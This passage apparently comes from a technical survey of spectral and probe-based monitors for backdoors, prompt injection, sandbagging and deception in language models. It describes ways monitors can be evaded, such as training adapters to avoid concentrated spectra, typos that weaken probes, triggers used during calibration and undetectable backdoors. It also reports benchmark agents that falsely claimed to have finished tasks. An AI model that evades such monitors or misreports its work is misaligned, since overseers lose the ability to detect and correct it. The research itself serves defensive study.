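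Many current models use rotary position encoding, which restricts R. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The change of weights then cancels only if R commutes with all of these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that a rotation R must therefore act on each pair separately. The same condition also allows each pair to have its own scale. For d = 128, R then has 64 angles and 64 scales instead of 16,384 free entries.

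The 64 scales can still change the spectrum, but not arbitrarily. If one pair has singular values of 4 and 4 and another has 1 and 1, rescaling can make all four equal to 2. But if a pair has singular values of 4 and 1, their ratio stays at 4 under any rescaling.

Position encoding does not affect the value and output matrices, so one can still multiply the value matrix by any invertible R and the output matrix by R's inverse without changing the model's output. The feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models allow a similar change. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that one can multiply a unit's incoming "up" weights by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant.

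One possible reason that α correlates with quality is that training does not select among equivalent versions at random. Weight decay, for example, penalises large squared weights. The squared weights of W_Q and W_K add up to 19, 12.25 and 10 in the three versions in the table, so weight decay pushes training towards the last one, in which the two matrices contribute equally. Models trained in the same way may therefore arrive at comparable versions. This would also help to explain why the correlation can disappear when training methods change.

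The product W_QW_Kᵀ avoids most of the problem because R does not change it. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses spectra that such changes do not affect to detect when a developer has reused another model's weights. Comparing models still requires standardising the product, because the normalisation step before an attention layer multiplies each hidden dimension by a learned constant, and part of that constant can be moved into W_Q, W_K and W_V without changing any output.

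### Copying heads

In at least one case, the eigenvalues of a weight product indicate what an attention head does. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues presented this case in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a study of small attention-only transformers. They multiplied four matrices: the embedding, which turns a token into a hidden state; the head's value and output matrices; and the unembedding, which turns a hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The product, called the full output-value circuit M, has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entry M_ab is the amount by which full attention to token b raises the score of token a.

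The rows and columns of M correspond to the same list of tokens, so its eigenvalues can be interpreted directly. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, attending to the combination of tokens v raises the scores of that same combination. A head with mostly positive eigenvalues therefore tends to copy the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues summarised this by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, and inspecting individual entries of M supported this. The transformation R cannot affect the result because it cancels between the value and output matrices.

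They cautioned that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. The eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, which allows cases like this one for a vocabulary of two tokens:

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the score of token 1** | −1 | −2 |
| **Effect on the score of token 2** | 3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the summary score is 1, the maximum. But attending to token 1 lowers token 1's score and raises token 2's. The eigenvalues of M add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average.

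In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested copying more directly in GPT-2 small, which also has feed-forward blocks. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They took each name's hidden state after the first feed-forward block and passed it through a head's value and output matrices. They used this state because the embedding no longer represents what later heads receive. For the three heads that mainly supply the answer, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

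Other heads in that model do the reverse and lower the score of the token they attend to. In 2023, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found that one of these heads put the attended token among the ten whose scores it lowered most for about 85% of the vocabulary.

These tests show what a head writes if it attends to a token. Whether it attends to the right token depends on the input, so a copying head can repeat a wrong name from the prompt.

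### Detecting a planted change

Suppose someone adds a small change to a weight matrix, and a monitor looks for it in the singular values. The simplest change has rank one, meaning it responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, work out when such a change becomes visible in a large random matrix.

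Take a square matrix with n rows whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance 1/n. With this normalisation its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Add θuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and θ is the strength of the change. As n grows, the largest singular value approaches

θ + 1/θ if θ > 1, and 2 otherwise

and the squared cosine of the angle between the corresponding singular vector and u approaches 1 − 1/θ² above the threshold and 0 below it.

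| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.167 | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

At θ = 1.5, the change produces an outlier above the edge, and the outlier's singular vector points roughly in the planted direction. A change with θ = 0.8 is below the threshold, where the formula θ + 1/θ does not apply. The largest singular value stays at the edge instead of rising to 2.05, and its singular vector carries no information about the change.

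Even a small change can be detected. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a change of strength 1.5 accounts for about 0.055% of the total squared weight and typically alters each entry by about 2% of its usual size. Random variation makes changes near the threshold harder to detect. At θ = 1.05, the outlier would be at 2.002, but the edge of the spectrum for a matrix this size varies by a few thousandths.

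The same calculation explains a diagnostic in *SETOL*. WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern, and checks whether an eigenvalue still exceeds the random edge. Martin and Hinrichs call such an eigenvalue a correlation trap. It can come from a few huge entries or from a slightly non-zero average. Adding a constant to every entry is a rank-one change, and with 4,096 rows, the change has a strength above 1 if the constant is larger than 1/64 of the entries' standard deviation. *SETOL* associates large traps with lower accuracy in some cases but notes that a shifted average may be harmless.

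Trained weights differ from the random model in ways that can make detection harder or easier. Their spectra often have heavy tails, and an outlier at 2.167 would go unnoticed among learned singular values of 5 or 10. The analyst also cannot measure the edge directly, because there is no sharp edge. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates an edge from each matrix's median singular value and warns that the estimate is therefore only approximate.

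The theorem also assumes that the planted directions are independent of the existing weights. Fine-tuning violates this assumption because each update depends on the weights it modifies. If a change of strength 0.8 lined up exactly with the random matrix's top singular vectors, it would raise the largest singular value from 2 to 2.8 and be easy to see. If it lined up with singular vectors that have much smaller singular values, the resulting singular value could stay within the bulk.

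An analyst who has a trusted copy of the original weights can avoid the threshold by subtracting them from the current weights. Martin examines Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models this way, subtracting the weights of the base model. Any planted rank-one change, however weak, is then all that remains, unless legitimate fine-tuning has altered the same matrix.

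## Backdoors, prompt injection and deception

Spectral features have detected planted backdoors and prompt injections in controlled tests, but no published study appears to have tested attention or weight spectra on strategic deception. The evidence on deception comes mainly from linear probes on hidden states, which detect some kinds of lies well but often fail on kinds not in their training data.

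### Backdoors in training data

Spectral defenses against backdoors began with image classifiers. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to a few training images and gives them a false label. The trained classifier then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the altered images among all training images with the same label. They recorded the classifier's hidden representation of each image, subtracted the average, and computed the direction in which the representations varied most (the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix). They scored each image by its squared position along this direction, removed the images with the highest scores, and retrained the classifier.

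Suppose that the attacker has poisoned a share ε of the images, and that their average representation differs from that of the clean images by a vector Δ. If both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, the variance of the mixture along Δ is

1 + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

With 5% of the images poisoned and a Δ of length 10, the variance along Δ is 5.75, so the top eigenvector points along Δ. With a Δ of length 2, the variance is only 1.19, and real images could easily vary more than that in another direction. The defender doesn't need a clean reference model but does need the training data, which users of a published language model rarely have.

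### Backdoors in LoRA adapters

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, while keeping the model's original weights fixed. For each weight matrix W it adapts, the adapter holds two thin matrices, and the model adds their product ΔW to W. People share adapters on public websites, so a user may download one with a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, screened adapters without running the model. They took ΔW for the query, key, value and output matrices of one layer and computed five statistics from each:

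- the largest singular value
- the overall size (the Frobenius norm)
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of these shares
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

One hypothesis is that a backdoor concentrates the update in a few directions, because it only has to connect a trigger to a response. For example, singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a top share of 0.40 and an entropy of 1.28. The more concentrated values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a top share of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.71.

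A logistic regression on the 20 numbers classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The method needs no separate reference model, because the adapter is the difference from the base. But it needs labelled adapters for each base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 benign and 100 poisoned ones.

The test was easier than screening adapters on a public website would be. Training and test adapters had the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The benign test adapters came from four datasets that also appeared in training. There were only 50 of them, too few to confirm the low false-alarm rate needed on a real site, where almost all adapters are presumably benign. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about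 it could penalise a concentrated spectrum while training the adapter.

The best single statistic for Llama was the kurtosis of the entries, which is not a spectral measure. Its average AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.800 for the top share and 0.748 for entropy. Rotating a matrix changes its kurtosis but not its singular values, so the detector partly depends on how the update is aligned with individual coordinates.

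### Subtracting the base model

A fine-tuned model often comes as a complete set of weights, and an analyst who has the base model can subtract its weights to get the change, ΔW. The top output-side singular vectors of ΔW are the directions in which the change affects the hidden states most strongly. A monitor can measure the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and these directions, and raise an alarm when the value leaves the range seen in normal traffic. In tests on 13 models with planted backdoors, this approach caught the first use of the trigger in every trial for nine models and in at least 44% of trials for the other four, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

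This monitor combines hidden states with singular vectors, which most spectral summaries discard. It needs no examples of the trigger, but if an attacker uses the trigger while the monitor is still learning the normal range, the monitor will treat it as normal.

Subtracting the original weights removes the threshold they set for detecting rank-one changes, but legitimate fine-tuning can set a new one. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites a comparison in which a fully fine-tuned weight matrix had much the same spectrum as the original matrix with random noise added. If the legitimate part of ΔW resembles noise, a planted change is detectable only above a threshold proportional to the size of that noise. When the update's entries are a hundredth as large as the weights, the threshold is a hundred times lower than it would be without subtraction, so an analyst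 who has the base model can still detect much smaller changes.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor some kinds of models so that no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

### Convergence between layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents LCF, a single monitor for backdoors, prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). LCF needs neither a base model nor examples of attacks. It uses only the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything.

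LCF subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next layer's and scores how unusual the difference is compared with 200 clean examples. It combines the layers' scores into a Mahalanobis distance, using their covariance matrix on the clean examples. This distance divides the squared deviation along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, which is the variance in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance where the variance is 4, but 16 where it is 0.25. Because LCF calibrates on clean data, it gives most weight to directions in which normal inputs hardly vary, whereas Tran and colleagues search the direction of greatest variance because their data already contain the poisoned images.

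Min and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and task on each of four models:

| Model | Triggered inputs missed, all combinations | Missed, after exclusions | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

They excluded one combination each for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, in which LCF missed about 77% of triggered inputs. Those two models gave backdoor-like answers even to clean prompts, which violates the method's assumption that a backdoor stays dormant without its trigger. An ordinary evaluation might well notice such a model, but LCF did not. False alarms are the larger problem in practice because LCF replaces flagged answers with a safe fallback message, which would leave about one clean request in seven unanswered.

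In prompt injection tests, LCF caught every text instruction injected into emails and questions about code, on all four models. Injected code was harder to detect when the surrounding text was also code, and recall ranged from 43% on Llama-3 to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Across pairs of clean and injected prompts, larger increases in length went with smaller increases in the score, so longer inputs did not explain the results.

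A control experiment suggests that LCF partly measures how far a prompt is from the calibration data. Harmful requests without any jailbreak technique triggered the alarm 27% of the time on Llama-3 and 92% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the larger model recognises harmful content. However, the calibration examples were ordinary instructions, so harmless but unusual requests might also trigger the alarm. Testing such requests would be a useful further control.

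Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, measures how hidden states move between turns of a conversation instead of between layers. An attacker who first builds trust and then escalates moves the hidden states further in total than an ordinary user does. Adding five measures of this movement raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8% on synthetic conversations.

Small changes in wording can also disrupt hidden-state monitors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi found that about three common typos per message lowered an injection probe's recall by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe read a single token position, and recalibrating it did not fully restore its performance.

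### Must an injection lower connectivity?

*Spectral Guardrails*, a 2026 workshop paper on prompt injection, makes a stronger claim than any of these detectors require. It presents a proof that a successful injection must collapse the attention graph's algebraic connectivity, which is another name for the Fiedler value. (The similarly named *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* concerns tool calls.)

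A version of this claim holds under a strong assumption about attention. Suppose that the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, has s of the text's n tokens, and that the later tokens give these s tokens a total attention of C. The Fiedler value λ₂ of the symmetrised graph then satisfies

λ₂ ≤ nC / (2s(n − s))

This follows from assigning n − s to every system token and −s to every other token. The resulting vector f sums to zero, so fᵀLf / fᵀf is an upper limit on the Fiedler value, λ₂. With 100 system tokens and 100 later ones, the limit is 0.4 if the later tokens give 40% of their attention to the system prompt, and 0.02 if they give 2%. An injection that stopped all later tokens from attending to the system prompt would therefore force λ₂ close to zero.

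But a model can follow an injected instruction without ignoring the system prompt. Let token 1 be the operator's instruction, token 2 the injected one and token 3 the response, and suppose that token 2 gives 0.75 of its attention to token 1:

| Response | Attention to operator's instruction | Attention to injected instruction | Attention to itself | Fiedler value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the operator | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
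| Follows the injection | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Here the successful injection raises the Fiedler value. If the response that followed the operator's instruction had given 0.60 to that instruction and 0.30 to the injected one, the two Fiedler values would be equal, as in the earlier "slept" example.

Some injections, such as those meant to make the model reveal its system prompt, succeed only if the model attends to that prompt.

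Attention sinks also limit how far the Fiedler value can fall. Suppose every token gives at least a share c of its attention to the start marker, averaged over the heads. After symmetrisation, the edges to the marker form a star whose weights are all at least c/2. A star whose edges all have weight c/2 has a Fiedler value of c/2, and adding edges or increasing their weights cannot lower it, so λ₂ is at least c/2. If c is 0.3, no injection can push the Fiedler value below 0.15 unless it weakens the sink.

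The claim that a working injection is mathematically incompatible with a healthy attention graph can therefore hold only under assumptions that exclude these cases. Whether real injections meet those assumptions has to be tested. Harmless English sentences in the passive voice also lowered connectivity sharply in Noël's tests of Phi-3-mini, so low connectivity is not specific to injections.

The detector itself, a logistic regression on several graph measures from every layer, had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99 across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. It beat DeBERTa-v3, a text classifier, on two of three benchmarks. On the benchmark where wording helped least, it reached 0.965, while TF-IDF, which only weights words by how often they occur, reached 0.951, so vocabulary alone was enough to separate most of the attacks. These scores do not test the proof either, because a logistic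 regression can use a rise in connectivity as easily as a fall, and can rely on the other measures.

### Attempted and successful injections

An operator may want to know whether the model obeyed an injection, which is different from whether the text contains one. *BASIS* (2026) trains separate probes for the two questions. Its features measure how each head divides its attention between the instructions and the supplied data, so the monitor has to know which tokens belong to which part. The application usually has this information because it assembled the prompt, but a list of eigenvalues discards it.

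Graph measures can change during an attack without indicating whether it worked. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared 30 pairs of ordinary and jailbreak prompts, using graphs of how internal features influence one another. The correlation between the size of the graph's change and the attack's success was 0.21 in one analysis and −0.12 in another, and neither was statistically significant. Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. *GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) combines structural features of information routing with semantic features to detect jailbreaks, which may work better than using structure alone.

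### The nearest test of sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to avoid restrictions. *The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that sandbagging changes the shape of attention maps. This study is the closest thing to a direct test, though it uses persistent homology rather than eigenvalues. Persistent homology turns strong attention into short distances, connects tokens at increasing distances, and records when loops appear and disappear.

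Tsai and colleagues put warnings, such as a notice that high performance may lead to compliance reviews, before product reviews and other texts. With these warnings, the loops disappeared sooner, and their number peaked at a distance threshold of about 0.011 instead of 0.013. Tsai and colleagues call this topological compression. According to *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026), earlier work found a similar effect in the hidden states of six language models under prompt injection and backdoors.

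The experiment is evidence that the prefixes change attention, but it does not show that any model sandbagged. Most of the models were BERT-type models, which do not write answers, and the sandbagged answers in the paper are illustrations, not real outputs. The prefixes also made the texts longer and changed their wording, so a harmless prefix of the same length might have the same effect. Each model was tested on only 20 samples per condition.

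### Linear probes on hidden states

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Unlike a spectrum, it can respond to one particular direction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of prompts (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). One system prompt in each pair described the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. In both, the user asked for a fact and the assistant began to state a true one. They cut the statement off while it could still become true or false. The researchers applied the probe to the same text in both versions, so it could distinguish them only by how the system prompt had changed the hidden states.

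Their logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.964 on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used the same design with Llama-3.1-8B and got only 0.706. They attribute the gap to model size. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Caught in the Act*. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. A negative result on a model as small as GPT-2 would therefore be weak evidence about current models.

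Bajwa and Poesio's best probe reached 0.992 on another test set, AI Liar. The two examples in each pair have the same question and answer, and only information in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive. The probe therefore can't have relied on differences in the answer's wording, but it may have detected traces of the system prompt instead of an intention to deceive. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states barely changed how deceptive the model's own answers were, so this result doesn't support the idea that the direction controls lying.

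The results become much less consistent when the type of lie changes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four kinds of lies. The last column of the table gives results for probes trained on half of the test set, using hidden states from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

| Lie | AUROC, earlier layer | AUROC, later layer | Trained on the same lie, later layer |
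|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The hidden states clearly contain information that separates the answers, though some of it may be specific to each dataset. A probe trained on other lies does not use it reliably. An AUROC of 0.13 means the direction of the signal has reversed, as it does for conductance on different hallucination benchmarks.

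*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) investigated this failure with Llama-3.1-8B. Probes were trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging and on a simulated trader who conceals insider trading. The AUROC was 0.706 for the trader's written report, 0.874 for the trader's reply when asked to confirm what had happened, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

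They then expressed the training data in its principal components (the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix) and searched for a small set on which the same training would transfer. About 15 components raised the AUROC to 0.929 for the report, and about 14 raised it to 0.832 for sandbagging. The search used labelled examples of the new lies, so these figures are upper limits on what selection can achieve. Choosing the same number of components by greatest variance did far worse on both tasks.

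Statistics of the covariance eigenvalues, like those in EigenTrack, mostly reflect the directions of greatest variance, which were not the directions that transferred. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found something similar when models followed instructions to lie. Principal components separated truth from deception on simple, curated statements but not on more complex datasets, where a linear probe could still decode the model's answer.

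### Probes on agents

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied deception in agents that carry out everyday tasks with email, shopping and other applications. They added pressure, such as a conflicting order from a superior or a limit on searches, to 477 tasks and kept a version of each without it. A language model compared the agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all of them. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

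Zhang and colleagues tested linear probes on runs by Gemini models. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-alarm rate per turn | Recall, false claims | Recall, all deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length, and a rate of 5% would flag 56%. Only 37 runs contained false claims, so the recall of 18.9% means the probe caught seven.

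Zhang and colleagues passed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its hidden states, not those of Gemini, which wrote the reports. Such a probe can detect a conflict between a report and earlier tool output, but it has no access to Gemini's intentions. The labels do not reflect intent either, because the judge checks only whether the report would mislead the user.

### Would a lie change the routing?

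The best reason to expect lying to leave a trace in attention is that it can require extra steps. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and traced how it did so. Chat models place a few formatting tokens between the question and the response. At around layer 10, these tokens attended to the subject of the question, and at around layers 11 and 12 to words such as "lie". The last token before the answer collected the result at around layer 13. Blocking these paths made the model worse at lying. When the model told the truth, it did not use the formatting tokens this way.

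Zeroing the outputs of 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying on questions it normally answered correctly to the level of ordinary hallucination. A monitor with separate features for each head might detect what those heads do. Averaging the heads in a layer would hide much of their effect, because if one of 32 heads moves half of a token's attention elsewhere, the averaged weights change by less than 0.02.

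But part of this pattern comes from the instruction, because the model attended to the word "lie" in the prompt. A model that deceives in pursuit of a goal learned in training has no such word to attend to. The fact that lying depends on certain heads also doesn't mean that their spectra change. A head can attend to the same tokens whether the model is lying or honest, and pass on different information because its value vectors differ.

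Backdoors, prompt injection and deception need not leave any sign in a spectral summary. A change confined to the last layer's values can reverse an answer without altering any attention map, and if a summary has the same distribution for honest and deceptive answers, no monitor based on it can beat chance. A competent lie may also resemble a correct answer more than an error does. Detectors such as LapEigvals were trained to recognise errors, so we have no good reason to assume that they would flag a lie by a model that could have answered correctly.

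Instructed lies probably leave some trace in individual attention heads, at least in the model that Huan and colleagues studied. We don't know whether strategic deception leaves a trace that carries over from one kind of lie to another, and the failures of hidden-state probes are a reason to doubt it.

### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would keep the prompt, the answer and its length the same and vary only the intent. One way is to fine-tune many copies of a model. Some copies learn a hidden goal and learn to deny it. Others receive similar training on a harmless subject and have no hidden goal, so the same denial is true. A third group learns a false belief and repeats it sincerely, which separates deception from error. The two models in *Telling FIBS* that deny a hidden goal are a small version of the first two groups.

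The researchers would ask every copy the same questions and keep the cases in which all groups generated the same answer on their own. Short answers such as "No, I don't" would make this feasible. Forcing the answer would be easier, but a model given a prewritten lie may not be in the same state as one that generated the lie itself. Because the text is identical, a classifier based on length or vocabulary would score exactly 0.5, so any higher score must come from the models' internals.

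The main danger is that a monitor learns to recognise the fine-tuning instead of the deception. With only one deceptive copy and one honest copy, asking a thousand questions would not help, because every lie would come from the same copy. Each copy therefore counts as one independent case, and the test must use copies that the monitor has not seen. With 40 deceptive and 40 honest copies, each with one average score, chance alone would produce an AUROC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of experiments, so detecting a weak signal would require more copies.

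The deception in the test set should also differ in type from the deception in the training set. A monitor trained on hidden goals could be tested on sandbagging or on an agent that conceals a failed task. Researchers should compare attention spectra with sink scores, complete attention maps and a linear probe on the same cases. If only the linear probe succeeded, the hidden states would contain evidence of deception that the spectra lose. If the complete maps also succeeded, the loss would come from compressing the maps into spectra. If every method worked on hidden goals and failed on sandbagging, the monitors would have learned to detect only one kind of deception, as existing probes often do.
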